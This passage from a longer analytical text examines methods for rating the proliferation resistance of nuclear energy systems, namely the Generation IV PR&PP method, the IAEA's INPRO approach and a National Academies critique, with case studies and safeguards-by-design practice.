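The labels describe resistance, so highly enriched uranium, which presents a weapon designer with the fewest problems, scores "very low". Repeated recycling reduces the share of the more readily fissile isotopes to only about 43 per cent in deep-burn plutonium, compared with 94 per cent in weapons-grade material. Revision 6 warns that deep-burn plutonium is still usable in a weapon. The ranking shows which materials a state would prefer, and a "high" score does not mean that a weapon is impossible. The low-enriched uranium on the scale is nominally 5 per cent uranium-235. High-assay fuel, which is more enriched but below 20 per cent, has no step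 of its own, so an analyst has to place it by judgement.

Material type describes the metal at the end of processing, so it also differs from the figure of merit that Bathke and colleagues calculated. A spent fuel assembly and a can of separated plutonium oxide can therefore have the same material type. The difference between them should appear in the measures of difficulty, cost and time, because the state has much more work to do on the assembly.

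Technical difficulty, cost, time and material type depend mainly on intrinsic features, but the state's skills also affect the difficulty, and its military budget affects the cost score. Detection probability and inspection efficiency depend on both intrinsic features and extrinsic measures. An open layout makes it easier for inspectors to follow the fuel, but the benefit depends on an agreement that lets them in and on the instruments they bring.

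The working group acknowledges that inspection efficiency is a flawed measure. A reactor with its own fuel factory on site will need more inspection than one whose fuel factory lies outside the scope of the assessment, even if the complete systems are identical. Some features that hinder proliferation also make more work for inspectors. Pebble-bed reactors, which run on many thousands of small fuel balls, can score poorly because inspectors have so many balls to count, although a state would have to divert a great many of them to get enough material for a weapon.

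### A worked example

Suppose that an invented state has to complete three steps, A, B and C, to obtain usable metal. Experts put its chances of technical failure at 10 per cent for A, 50 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C. If the steps are independent, the state succeeds only if all three succeed:

chance of failure = 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 1 − 0.405 = 59.5 per cent

Technical difficulty is therefore "medium". The project costs $200 million a year, which is 10 per cent of the state's $2 billion military budget, so cost is "low". The steps take 2, 12 and 4 months, one after another, for a total of 18 months, so time is "medium". The product is reactor-grade plutonium, which is also "medium".

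Detection probabilities combine in the same way. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing step A, 60 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9), or 82 per cent, which is "high". Finally, the inspectors spend 20 days for every gigawatt-year of electricity the system produces. One divided by 20 is 0.05, which is "medium".

Small changes in the estimates can change the labels. If the experts raised the chance of failure at step B from 50 to 70 per cent, the total would rise to 75.7 per cent and the technical difficulty would become "high". The same $200 million would be 1 per cent of a $20 billion military budget, so the cost would drop to "very low" without any change to the plant. The total also depends on the assumption that the risks at each step are independent. If a shortage of trained chemists caused the risk of failure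 at every step, a state with enough chemists for step B would probably manage A and C as well, and the total could be as low as 50 per cent.

The rating categories are also wide. A 13-month project and a nine-year project are both rated "medium", although the longer one would give other governments far more time to respond.

If the same state refused all inspection, the detection probability from safeguards would fall to zero, but the scores for difficulty, cost, time and material would not change. At the invented plant, the project would still take 18 months and be more likely to fail than succeed. Whether that is enough depends on how and when the rest of the world would find out about the project.

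### Why there is no single score

Revision 6 does not combine the six labels into a weighted average, because choosing the weights would mean guessing what the state cares about. A government that fears sanctions may give up any route with a high chance of detection, while one that has already decided to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not care about being detected. The analyst should not assume either unless the threat definition specifies it.

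Analysts can compare some pathways without weighting the six measures. In an illustrative table, the working group describes one pathway with low resistance in technical difficulty and inspection efficiency, and very low resistance on the other four measures. A second pathway has the same or slightly higher resistance on all six, so on these measures a state would have no reason to choose it over the first. A third is technically easier than either but takes at least ten years, so only a state willing to wait might prefer it. The working group uses the term "efficient frontier" for the set of pathways that analysts can rank only by making such trade-offs. Investors use the same term for portfolios that trade risk against return.

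The assessment produces six scores for each important pathway, each with a range of uncertainty. Six scores are harder to use than one for a minister who wants to know which reactor is safest to export. But a single score could hide an easy, fast and cheap route behind a favourable result for inspection costs, as happened in a later application of the method.

Revision 6 is less firm about weights in its guidance on consulting experts. It allows experts to weigh the six measures when comparing systems, and warns that leaving the weights unstated can imply that all six matter equally. Even a profile of ratings without weights may therefore lead readers to count the "highs".

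### The sodium fast reactor case study

The working group developed the method on an invented site called the Example Sodium Fast Reactor. The site has four reactors cooled by liquid sodium, a dry fuel store, and a plant that reprocesses the spent fuel electrochemically in molten salt, a method called pyroprocessing. The group chose this reactor type because it considered sodium-cooled reactors the more mature of the Generation IV technologies and because design information was available, according to van der Ende, Cipiti and colleagues in *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PR&PP) Evaluation Methodology in Support of PR&PP*.

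The group carried out a first development study in 2004. It tried quantitative methods on the fuel plant in 2005 and 2006, and examined the whole site in 2007 and 2008. The whole-site study aimed, among other things, to demonstrate the method on an entire system and to check that it worked at different levels of design detail (Generation IV International Forum, 2011). The final report came out in October 2009 and covered diversion, misuse, breakout and theft.

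With reasonable assumptions about the design and the inspections, the analysts could identify the attractive targets fairly completely, but in practice they could not list every pathway. Rough qualitative analysis gave useful results even when much of the design was missing. When the analysts compared versions of the design under a misuse threat, they could detect even small differences between them. These small differences may not mean much, since the experts' uncertainty may well be larger.

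The breakout threat proved hard to place on the time scale because the time to a weapon depends on when and why the state breaks out, as well as on the reactor. A state that had planned its breakout could do much of the work in secret beforehand. One that broke out because inspectors had caught it would have to improvise, perhaps by accepting worse material or switching to another target.

Early in a project, analysts have to assume details that nobody has settled, such as how long a door would delay an intruder. The study group realised that these assumptions, if written down, could become requirements for the detailed design. Engineers can check their design against such requirements, which they could not do with an informal opinion that the plant is "resistant". If they later install a weaker door, the analysts know which part of the assessment to redo.

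*Implications for advanced safeguards derived from PR&PP case study results*, a paper from Los Alamos, also used the study to plan inspections, by considering how safeguards would work on a site with several fuel-cycle plants. Sharing a site reduces transport, but inspectors have to follow material through reactors, where they can count assemblies, and through a reprocessing plant, where they have to measure the material.

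### How the experts reach their estimates

No one has a large record of diversions from sodium-cooled reactors, so the numbers come largely from experts. In 2008, Los Alamos staff and others supported the working group by running a formal elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert judgements, on the example site. Revision 6 sets out a procedure based on this kind of work, with a panel small enough for ordinary projects. Larger elicitations in other fields can involve hundreds of experts, take years and cost millions of dollars.

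The organisers choose four to six experts with different backgrounds, including reactor engineering, safeguards and non-proliferation, and train them in the method. A facilitator with no stake in the result sends each expert a questionnaire and a package describing the threats, the plant, the pathways and the working assumptions. The experts first work separately. They can challenge the assumptions, and they estimate the measures for each segment, stating their uncertainty and their reasons.

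The facilitator's team then circulates a draft that shows where the estimates differ. The experts explain or revise their answers, receive a second draft, and finally meet to try to reach a consensus. The facilitator is supposed to guard against groupthink.

The method should remove some common errors. Revision 6 cites research showing that experts in informal settings often ignore or underestimate uncertainty and are influenced by their colleagues' beliefs. People also tend to stay close to the first number they hear. Asking experts for written estimates before any discussion reduces the influence of a confident colleague, and the training warns them about the other biases.

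But the procedure does not show whether the experts are right. Weather forecasters, whose field also uses elicitation, can check their forecasts the next day. Engineers who estimate accident risks can check some of their figures against records of failed pumps and valves. An expert who gives a diversion a 50 per cent chance of technical failure will probably never see it attempted. Five experts may also agree because they trained at the same laboratories and read the same reports. The record of their reasons helps because an outsider can dispute a stated reason but has little basis for disputing a number given without one.

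Secrecy limits this kind of checking. Weapons laboratories classify information about weapon design, and the IAEA does not disclose the concealment strategies it assumes when planning inspections at particular plants. Analysts can publish a result without those details by using broad categories such as "reactor-grade plutonium", but this makes the result approximate.

### White papers on six reactor types

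The Forum is developing six types of reactor. Its working group and the committees responsible for the designs have examined all six. They published a first set of white papers in 2011 and agreed in 2017 to update it. *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection White Papers* (Cipiti, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) summarises the new versions, which are qualitative overviews that use parts of the method, such as its threats and targets. They are less detailed than the fast reactor case study.

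The form of the fuel makes the biggest difference to inspection. Supercritical water reactors, which run at higher temperatures and pressures than today's water-cooled plants, use solid assemblies that are visible to cameras in any position, so inspectors could rely largely on existing methods. Sodium-cooled reactors also have assemblies that inspectors can count, but operators handle them under liquid sodium with special equipment. This makes the fuel harder to see, though the white paper suggests that it may be an advantage because it also makes the fuel harder to reach.

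Molten salt reactors vary the most. Some use solid fuel, but in others the fuel is dissolved in the salt, so inspectors have no separate fuel items to count. The Generation IV International Forum's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Crosscutting Topics* (2022), a companion to the white papers, compares a liquid-fuelled reactor to a chemical plant and predicts that inspectors will need the accounting methods of a reprocessing facility. A state would have to remove a large amount of highly radioactive salt to obtain one significant quantity, which is a real obstacle. However, measurement errors may make it difficult to prove that all the salt is still there.

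Very high temperature reactors raise a similar problem. In one version, the fuel sits in graphite blocks that inspectors can count, while in the other, graphite balls containing the fuel pass continuously through the core. Cipiti and colleagues report that a state would need roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of these balls for one significant quantity of uranium or plutonium, and that industry has no mature way yet to separate the material inside. But inspectors could not identify each ball, so they would count the balls going in and out, measure how much of the fuel in each had been used, and probably monitor the whole handling system with seals and cameras.

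The companion report says that a single assembly of solid fuel should preferably contain much less than one significant quantity. A state would then have to remove many assemblies to obtain that amount, which gives inspectors many chances to notice. The rule stops helping when the items are so small and numerous that nobody can track them individually, as with the graphite balls.

The white papers are more optimistic about the lead-cooled and gas-cooled fast reactors than some of the evidence supports. Both would recycle plutonium together with other heavy elements, and the white papers count the absence of pure plutonium as an advantage, but Bathke and colleagues had calculated that such mixtures are still attractive for weapons. The white paper on lead-cooled reactors adds that their fuel cycle needs no enrichment, but a country that ran the whole cycle would need reprocessing, which is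 also a sensitive technology. The case for the smallest lead-cooled design is stronger because its core would stay sealed for its whole life, so a country could use it without handling fuel.

Fast reactors can also have "blankets", assemblies of uranium around the core that capture neutrons and produce high-quality plutonium in low concentrations. Cipiti and colleagues report that designers could add other heavy elements to the blankets to make this plutonium less useful, and that established inspection methods could cover the remaining risk. The intrinsic feature and the inspections are more convincing together than either would be alone.

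The design committees described their own reactors and helped to write the assessments. The assessments therefore drew on good information, but people with an interest in a design helped to judge it. The working group's involvement reduces this problem, although its members also belong to organisations in countries that are developing these reactors.

### Reprocessing and the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

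The method also played a part in an argument over American policy. In 2006 the Bush administration launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a programme to spread nuclear power abroad and revive reprocessing at home. The administration promoted new processes partly because they would not yield pure plutonium. An article from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, objected that the administration had come to favour a minor variant of PUREX, the established process, and that the resulting mixture of uranium and plutonium would be as vulnerable to theft or diversion as plutonium alone.

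Bari, Cheng and Phillips, in *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing Technologies* (2009), compared the proposed alternatives with PUREX. They found only a modest reduction in risk, mainly in the risk from non-state groups.

INFCE and NASAP had reached much the same conclusion in 1980, and Bathke and colleagues reached it by calculation in 2009, the same year as Bari and colleagues. This agreement is reassuring, but less so than if the teams had been independent. Staff of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked on both 2009 studies, and any expert on the subject would have known the 1980 conclusions.

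The argument continues over pyroprocessing. *Nuclear fuel reprocessing* (Woo, Chirayath and Fuhrmann, 2020) explains that the process produces one ingot of depleted uranium and another that is half uranium and half a mix of plutonium and other heavy elements. Because it yields no pure plutonium, pyroprocessing seems to pose a lower risk than PUREX. The paper also examines the technical challenges of safeguarding such a plant, which a comparison of the products alone would miss. Under the Generation IV method, any such difficulty should lower the scores for detection probability or inspection efficiency and so count against pyroprocessing.

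### Later applications

Researchers outside the working group have applied the method to several fast reactors, including MYRRHA, a Belgian design driven by a particle accelerator, and the European Molten Salt Fast Reactor. Van der Ende and colleagues see an opportunity to apply it at Moltex, a company that wants to recycle spent fuel in Canada. Moltex has so far made its own preliminary assessment, based on the IAEA's list of intrinsic features, to argue that inspectors could suitably safeguard its plant.

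In *Proliferation resistance analysis of Offshore Floating Nuclear Power Plant*, Hara and Sagara (2025) applied the method to a floating plant about 30 km from the coast that might ship its fuel to and from land. They assumed that an advanced industrial state secretly diverts fuel, for example inside a transport cask that the operator declares empty.

The study changed the method in two useful ways. It replaced the five categories of material with calculated values for critical mass and heat, so that fuels within one category could receive different scores. As a result, fresh fuel containing plutonium dropped from "medium" to "low" resistance. The study also added a seventh measure, the number of times a year that the operator moves fuel, because every movement is an opportunity for diversion. Fewer, larger shipments improve this score, but the measure does not account for the size of each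 shipment, and the study considers moving as many as 1,380 assemblies at once.

Their overall result is less convincing. They took the highest of the seven scores as the resistance of the whole system, although Revision 6 avoids combining measures into one result. In one of their cases, the state hides fresh plutonium-bearing fuel in a supposedly empty cask. Resistance is "very low" for technical difficulty, cost, time and detection probability, and "low" for material type. It is "high" for inspection efficiency and for the number of movements, so the overall result is "high". Yet for a state that wanted a bomb, this route would be easy, cheap and fast, and inspectors would probably not detect it.

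Hara and Sagara conclude that floating plants are no less resistant overall than plants on land. That may be true, but their rule would hide many of the differences that could disprove it. If they had taken the lowest score instead, this case would have been rated "very low". The full profile of scores shows the problem without either rule.

### What designers can change

A team from several American laboratories used the method to compare four general types of reactor. The team had not released its results when Revision 6 appeared, but it shared what it had learned about the method. Designers directly influence three of the six measures: material type, detection probability and inspection efficiency. For instance, a designer can give inspectors fewer places to watch by reducing the number of doors through which fuel passes. The other three measures, difficulty, cost and time, depend heavily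 on the state and on work it would do elsewhere, so a designer can affect them only indirectly.

Revision 6 adds that for some threats, difficulty, cost and time may be such weak barriers that detection probability becomes the most important measure. This is likely for an industrial state with its own chemists and engineers. For such a state, the assessment depends heavily on inspectors, even though the method was meant to measure built-in resistance.

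Detection probability is also one of the hardest measures to estimate early on. Before anyone has planned the inspections, analysts may enter the detection rate they want the future system to achieve. This is a sensible way to set a requirement, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a finding. The estimates are weaker still outside declared plants, and the working group notes that the IAEA has no numerical detection goals for clandestine facilities. The group's warnings about uncertainty are clear in the method, but a one-page brief may leave them out. A committee of the US National Academies has criticised the usefulness of such assessments for policy.

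The method is most convincing when it compares two versions of one plant against the same threat. Many of the uncertain estimates, such as the state's skill at making metal, are then the same for both versions, so analysts can concentrate on the effect of the design change. An engineer deciding where to put a fuel hatch can use the comparison even if the experts are wrong about the absolute chance of detection. The method is much less useful to a government comparing a pebble-bed reactor in one country with a molten salt reactor in another, because the two cases share fewer estimates.

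The timing of an assessment affects how useful it is. *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology Applied to Gen IV* (2018), a conference paper on the first white papers and their revision, notes that when the first set appeared, the designs could be assessed only roughly, but designers could still change them. By the time the designs were detailed enough for a closer assessment, there was less opportunity to change them, so the results were more useful for showing researchers which inspection tools they would need.

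Some scores will also get worse after the plant opens. Revision 6 predicts that technical difficulty will fall over time because the host state "will continue to learn and increase capabilities". A country that runs a commercial enrichment plant would find a secret one easier to build, although it might still struggle to make certain components covered by other countries' export controls. Analysts can update their estimate every few years, but once the plant is built, inspections are much easier to change than the building.

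## The INPRO method and the limits of scoring

The IAEA's own method for assessing proliferation resistance is intended for a country that plans to start, maintain or enlarge a nuclear programme and wants to check its plans first. Generation IV analysts, by contrast, usually study a design for its developers or a sponsor. The IAEA's method belongs to the International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles (INPRO), which the IAEA launched in 2000. By the end of 2024, 46 countries and the European Commission had joined INPRO.

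An INPRO assessment considers whether a nuclear system is sustainable in six areas: economics, safety, waste, environmental impact, infrastructure and proliferation resistance. The system has to meet the criteria in every area, so cheap electricity cannot make up for a failure on proliferation resistance.

### From a principle to a checklist

The method's top-level principle is that states should use both intrinsic features and extrinsic measures throughout a system's life, so that the system remains an unattractive source of material for a weapon. Both are essential, and "neither can be considered sufficient by itself".

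The method sets five user requirements under the principle, each with two or three criteria. A criterion consists of an indicator, which the assessor examines, and an acceptance limit, the result that counts as a pass. For example, one requirement is that the system should make inspection easy. For one of its criteria, the indicator is whether inspectors could detect diversion and misuse, and the acceptance limit is that the IAEA can readily achieve its technical objectives. The assessor decides whether the system passes by answering more detailed questions, such as whether the operator's accounts give the location of all the material.

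Bojja and Scherer (2025) set out the revised method's eleven criteria in *INPRO Methodology for Proliferation Resistance of Fast Reactors and Fuel Cycles*, and the table summarizes them.

| Requirement | What the assessor examines | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| State commitments | Laws and policies; institutions | They meet the state's obligations and help the IAEA to apply safeguards |
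| Low attractiveness | Technology; nuclear material | The assessment addresses the attractiveness of everything in the state |
| Ease of safeguards | Effectiveness; efficiency | Inspectors can meet their objectives and work without undue delay |
| Multiple barriers | Intrinsic features; extrinsic measures | Several different barriers cover diversion and misuse |
| Optimisation in design | Design phases; operator's needs; state approval | Designers considered resistance throughout, the operator can work with the result and the state approves it |

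The assessor checks a state's commitments against a list that includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test ban treaty, export controls and agreements with the IAEA. Multinational ownership and dependence on imported fuel also count in a state's favour, because they limit what its government can do alone. According to a 2021 IAEA report, a state that has not brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force has a significant gap, because inspectors cannot then conclude that it has no undeclared nuclear material.

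To rate attractiveness, the assessor checks whether the country has any of eleven capabilities, ranging from reprocessing and enrichment to producing medical isotopes and handling radioactive material by remote control. The assessor then rates the country's nuclear material by its isotopes, quantity and chemical form, with metal as the most attractive form and waste as the least. "Very high" is the worst rating here, unlike on the Generation IV scales, where it is the best.

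Less than one significant quantity of material rates "very low", and 1,000 or more rate "very high". A large power reactor makes about 25 significant quantities of plutonium a year. If its spent fuel stayed on site, the plutonium alone would raise the store's rating to "high" after four years and "very high" after forty.

Under the requirement, attractiveness should be low, but the assessor only has to confirm that somebody has addressed it. A country with a reprocessing plant can therefore pass. In 2023 Scherer and colleagues explained that the method does not assume a state will have no attractive technology or material. The assessor has to explain why the planners chose a more attractive option and what they will do about it. The ratings therefore indicate how much protection the system needs, and a bad rating does not rule anything out.

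That protection comes partly from making inspection easier, often through safeguards by design, and partly from combining barriers. For the multiple-barriers requirement, the assessor looks for technically plausible ways to divert material or misuse a plant and checks what barriers stand in the way of each. An earlier INPRO project concluded that the barriers' robustness depends on how they work together, so counting them is not enough, and that it should be judged by whether IAEA inspectors can meet their objectives.

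The optimisation requirement is meant to prevent expensive changes after construction and features that operators cannot accept. Its last criterion is that the state approves the measures. This is sensible because the state is legally responsible for the plant, but the state is also the possible proliferator.

The assessment identifies gaps, which are criteria that the system does not meet, and does not produce a score. The designer may be able to close a gap by changing the plant, or the government by signing an agreement. With a new technology, the gap may instead show where research is needed, for example if nobody has an instrument that can measure the fuel. The IAEA's *NES Series under preparation* (2025), a list of forthcoming publications, adds that somebody should estimate the cost of the improvement, since the system also has to be economic.

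### From the 2008 manual to the revision

The 2008 manual on proliferation resistance had the same number of requirements but 17 criteria. In 2012 eleven countries and the European Commission began PROSA, a project led by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute to simplify the assessment. The IAEA published the results in August 2021.

PROSA kept only three requirements: state commitments, detectability of diversion and misuse, and multiple barriers. It moved part of the optimisation requirement into detectability and dropped the attractiveness requirement, on the grounds that no intrinsic barrier is sufficient without adequate safeguards. A country buying a single plant identical to one inspectors already cover elsewhere might need to show only that its commitments were in order.

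The argument for dropping attractiveness is that inspectors have to come whatever the material is. But the type of material affects how often they come and how much they have to measure, so PROSA's assessors still had to catalogue it. The type of material also matters if the inspectors are expelled. The PROSA report acknowledges that a poor material would still be technically difficult to use after a breakout, but it also says that proliferation resistance, as INPRO defines it, "does not exist apart from safeguards". On that definition, proliferation resistance no longer applies once a state breaks out of its agreements, although this is when a technical delay would be most useful.

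The group revising the manual restored both requirements, kept the number of criteria down to eleven and covered attractiveness more fully than in 2008. It also slightly changed the basic principle, which now covers all nuclear material, where the 2008 version mentioned only fissile material, and replaces "shall", a word the IAEA reserves for safety standards, with "should".

The new manual has been slow to appear. The IAEA's web page *Assessment Methodology for Innovative Nuclear Energy Systems (INPRO Methodology)*, which describes the position at the start of 2020, lists it as being in the publication pipeline. In February 2025 the IAEA still classed it as a manuscript being drafted, and that August Bojja and Scherer said a preprint should be ready soon. It seems not to have been published by December 2026. Assessors can work from drafts, but outsiders checking a result may not have the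 full rules used to produce it.

### An assessment of small reactors in Sweden

Olaru, Branger and Grape of Uppsala University used a draft of the revised method to study small modular reactors in Sweden, which has six large reactors in operation and is considering new ones. Their study, *Integration of Small Modular Reactors in the Swedish Nuclear Energy System*, involved safeguards officers from the Forsmark nuclear site and the reactor company Westinghouse. In its hypothetical scenario, Forsmark gains three small water-cooled reactors and a dry store for the used fuel.

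The researchers' summary for Innovation News Network concentrates on the first three requirements. Sweden did well on commitments. Its plants have some foreign owners, it imports its fresh fuel, and it plans to bury used fuel without reprocessing. The researchers found one omission and recommended that Sweden ask for an IAEA advisory mission to check whether it has enough money and staff for safeguards as the number of plants grows.

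Swedish technology already rated "high" because the country has reactors and remote-handling equipment, and the new reactors did not change this. Fresh fuel stayed at "moderate", and used fuel in the cooling ponds stayed at "high". The main problem was the dry store, which would reach "high" after three years and "very high" within thirty, and would give Sweden a second concentration of used fuel alongside its central store. The researchers recommended that the designer, operator, regulator and inspectors agree early on a layout with a clear route for the fuel and suitable places for casks, seals and cameras.

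This is useful advice, and it came before anyone had fixed the layout. The researchers also concluded that Sweden could add reactors of this kind without further increasing proliferation risks. The technology ratings only weakly support that conclusion, because they record whether a country has a capability, not how much. Sweden would have received the same technology rating with thirty new reactors. The material ratings rise with quantity, which is how the researchers singled out the dry store.

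Assessors can easily overstate a result when they examine only part of a system. *Proliferation Resistance Assessment of Indonesian 10-MWt RDE Experimental Power Reactor* (Farawan, Husein and colleagues, 2024) applied the INPRO method to a small reactor that Indonesia planned. It assessed only intrinsic features, including the material, the technology and the chances of diverting fuel, and concluded that the reactor had strong proliferation resistance. That may be right about the design, but the basic principle is that intrinsic features are not enough by themselves, so assessing them alone cannot establish how resistant the whole system is.

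### How INPRO differs from the Generation IV method

The two methods share a definition, and some of the same specialists worked on both, but they produce different results. A Generation IV study gives six ratings for each pathway, so a designer can compare two versions of a plant against the same threat. An INPRO assessment gives a list of gaps that a government can act on directly, but the list may not show which of two acceptable designs would delay a weapons programme longer.

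INPRO also depends more on the assessor's honesty. The 2008 manual allowed for outside users, such as companies selling reactors and authorities that license exports, but PROSA concentrated on national teams, whose aims include reassuring other countries at minimal cost and with little interference in the plant. A government that has promised its voters a reactor has a reason to find few gaps, and one that secretly wants a bomb has a stronger reason. The IAEA strongly recommends that its INPRO and safeguards staff take part, which should help.

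The INPRO and Generation IV methods both leave out the likelihood that a state will try to get a weapon. INPRO also leaves out undeclared plants and illicit purchases, as Scherer and colleagues confirmed in 2025, and it assumes that the state has declared its nuclear system correctly and completely. The Generation IV method does include undeclared plants among its threats.

This is a large omission, because a state with a secret centrifuge plant could pass an INPRO assessment of its power reactors even if the assessment were accurate about every one of them. INPRO partly addresses this by checking whether the state has given inspectors the wider access they need to look for such a plant. A self-assessment probably can't do more, since a government hiding a plant would be unlikely to report it to its own reviewers.

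### The National Academies study

The US Department of Energy's nuclear energy office and the National Nuclear Security Administration wanted to know how much technical assessments could tell policy makers. They asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to find out. The resulting study, the National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), begins by separating resistance from risk. Some analysts define risk as a sum over all the pathways open to a state:

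risk = sum of (likelihood that the state tries a pathway × chance of success × consequences)

Proliferation resistance mainly affects the chance that an attempt at proliferation will succeed, and may also discourage a state from trying. The committee found that people often confuse resistance with risk, and that none of the methods it reviewed measured risk.

It examined six "predefined frameworks", in which experts rate a fixed list of attributes at each step of a fuel cycle. One was the Generation IV method. The others came from an American task force, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a French working group, Texas A&M University and a project on the most likely routes to a weapon. The Texas method converts 14 attributes into a number from 0, for complete vulnerability, to 1, for complete resistance to proliferation.

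The National Research Council committee left out INPRO because it was unfinished. According to the 2008 manual, which the committee quotes, INPRO's consultants had still not agreed on scales for some indicators or on acceptance limits. The findings about expert judgement may well apply to INPRO too, but the committee did not test this.

In an invented example from the study, experts rate 15 steps, from enrichment to waste disposal, as low, medium or high on ten attributes, giving 150 ratings. Analysts then apply ten weights and can reduce the table to one value. The problem with scoring is that nearly everything in this value, including the weights, is opinion, even though it looks like the output of a physical model.

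The committee thought the attributes were reasonable. It mainly criticised how analysts gathered and used expert opinions. None of the six methods documented how the analysts had chosen their experts, and none used a specialist in probability and decision analysis to help the experts express their judgements. Only the French and Japanese methods reported how changing some inputs affected the results. In practice, none provided a way to quantify the uncertainty of the final result, although the Generation IV guidance tells analysts to do so.

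The committee also judged that the improvements in Revision 6 of the Generation IV method were insufficient, partly because experts still filled in a survey form. It preferred a discussion in which experts have to defend their estimates to each other. The criticism seems a little harsh, since the Revision 6 procedure ends with a meeting.

Even with better procedures, every assessment would be valid for only a limited time. New fuel cycles might be 20 or 30 years from use, and nobody yet knew where a plant's pipes would run or which country would own it. Either could change the result.

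### What policy makers did with the results

The committee asked for examples of decisions in which a framework had played a part, and received two, both involving the Generation IV method. In the first, the Department of Energy compared fuel cycles with and without recycling for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. It found that their risks and benefits were complementary, so it identified no preferred option. However, the department favored recycling in a draft environmental statement it prepared in parallel.

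The second concerned South Korea, which wanted American consent to treat its used fuel by pyroprocessing. The United States had earlier decided that pyroprocessing did not count as reprocessing and was acceptable. A later assessment compared pyroprocessing and PUREX with leaving the fuel alone, and found a negligible difference between the two processes. The US government used this finding as part of its justification for changing its policy. South Korea contested the change, and the two countries began a ten-year joint study. The method does seem to have mattered in this case, though the committee could not say how much.

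Officials usually preferred to assemble a team of experts for each case, often with help from intelligence agencies. They distrusted single scores and worried that a published result would limit their options. Some also feared that people would read "proliferation resistant" as "proliferation-proof". They told the committee that the frameworks had not revealed any problem they did not already know about.

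That complaint has two possible explanations. The frameworks may be correct and the experts may already have known the answers, or the frameworks may return whatever the experts put into them, true or not. All six methods agreed with the general view that enrichment and reprocessing have the lowest barriers, but this is weak evidence that the methods work, because the people supplying the ratings already held that view.

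The committee judged a method's usefulness roughly by how often it was used, and admitted that this measure was subjective. Officials may ignore a good method because it is unfamiliar or inconvenient. The case-by-case teams they prefer also lack data, and the committee did not show that those teams make better predictions.

The National Research Council advised against a new or larger research programme on frameworks. It recommended that the two sponsoring agencies agree on a short set of questions for comparing new fuel cycles with the existing once-through cycle, and that they ask these questions early and again in more detail as a design develops. American officials already used seven set questions to review nuclear exports. The council also suggested borrowing methods from reactor safety for gathering expert opinion and calculating uncertainty, and wanted officials to state the assumptions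 and limits of every assessment.

The committee warned against oversimplifying. The Department of Energy planned to rate future fuel cycles with a figure of merit based on their materials. Such a figure omits the processing that could make a material more useful for weapons, and the committee noted that this omission had already caused trouble with pyroprocessing.

### The defence, and the problem of validation

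INPRO's developers can reply that much of this criticism concerns scores, which their method does not produce. In 2025 Scherer and colleagues described its purpose as finding weaknesses in a design and helping engineers correct them, over a working life that may approach a century. The method can show that a storage hall has nowhere to mount a camera without predicting what a government will do. A finding familiar to officials in Washington may also be new to a country planning its first reactor.

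The Generation IV working group has a similar defence, since its method keeps the six measures separate. The committee itself pointed out that no framework has to produce a single output. It accepted that frameworks can compare fuel cycles, show where inspection would add most, and give governments a common vocabulary, if analysts apply them well. It mainly objected to the claim that they could guide policy.

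The reply is partly convincing, but listing gaps also requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether the barriers are diverse enough or the burden on inspectors is acceptable. Bojja and Scherer also describe the revised method as good for comparing options, and a government that compares two reactors by their gaps may still rank them. If it does so by counting gaps, a missing agreement will count only as much as an awkwardly placed door.

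Some claims based on these methods are easier to validate than others. An outsider can check that a treaty is in force or that a camera can see every cask, and engineers can test an instrument on real fuel and measure its error. It is much harder to show that a plant with fewer gaps or better ratings is less likely to contribute to a bomb.

Suppose experts estimate that inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a diversion at a plant, but the true figure is 50 per cent. If states made three independent attempts, inspectors would catch all three about 51 per cent of the time if the experts were right, and 12.5 per cent of the time at the true rate. Three detections in a row would therefore be quite possible even though the experts were badly wrong. The real record is worse than this example, because attempts that nobody notices may never enter it, so a count of known attempts will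 tend to make detection look better than it is.

Analysts could still test whether a method gives consistent results by having two teams assess the same plant independently. Large differences between their results would show that the method depends too much on who uses it, though the teams could agree closely and both be wrong.

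## Experience of designing plants for inspection

Safeguards by design means considering the needs of IAEA inspection from the earliest stages of designing a plant. It aims to make diversion easier to detect rather than harder to carry out. For example, a second camera inside a plutonium store would not slow anyone removing material, but it would make inspectors more likely to find out. INPRO assessors already ask whether a plant is easy to inspect. Designers and inspectors have been trying to build such plants since the late 1970s, so there is practical experience as well as expert opinion.

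### From concept to decommissioning

A state under comprehensive safeguards has to give the IAEA design information about each new plant. Mayhew (2024), in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, explains that before 1992 the deadline was 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. By then the building was usually finished. The IAEA's Board of Governors then moved the deadline to the point when the state decides to build the plant or authorises its construction. In *Safeguards by design*, Whitlock, Newton and Lee, all IAEA staff, still consider this rather late, because the IAEA typically has to fit its seals and cameras into an existing design.

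Safeguards by design starts the discussion earlier. The IAEA describes it as a voluntary practice that adds no legal requirements. The people involved change as the project advances:

| Stage | Who talks to whom | What they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Designer and a safeguards specialist from the company, a national laboratory or the IAEA | How inspectors could count or measure the fuel, and whether they need new instruments |
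| Purchase | Customer and designer | Safeguards requirements in the contract |
| Early licensing | Designer and national regulator | Conflicts with safety and security |
| Decision to build | State and IAEA | Formal design information and the plan for inspections |
| Construction and commissioning | Operator, state and IAEA | Checks on pipes and rooms before they are closed, and calibration of instruments |
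| Operation | Operator, state and IAEA | Repairs, new equipment and changes to the plant |
| Decommissioning | Operator, state and IAEA | Removal of the material and of essential equipment |

The designer mainly supplies information about where nuclear material enters the plant, where it stops, how much will be there and in what form, and every way it could leave. A 2012 paper from Idaho National Laboratory, which Mayhew cites, recommends keeping alternative routes to a minimum, giving inspectors access to every flow and store of material, and setting clear boundaries between areas that have separate accounts. Even an opening in the shielding that is only for maintenance may need its own camera or detector.

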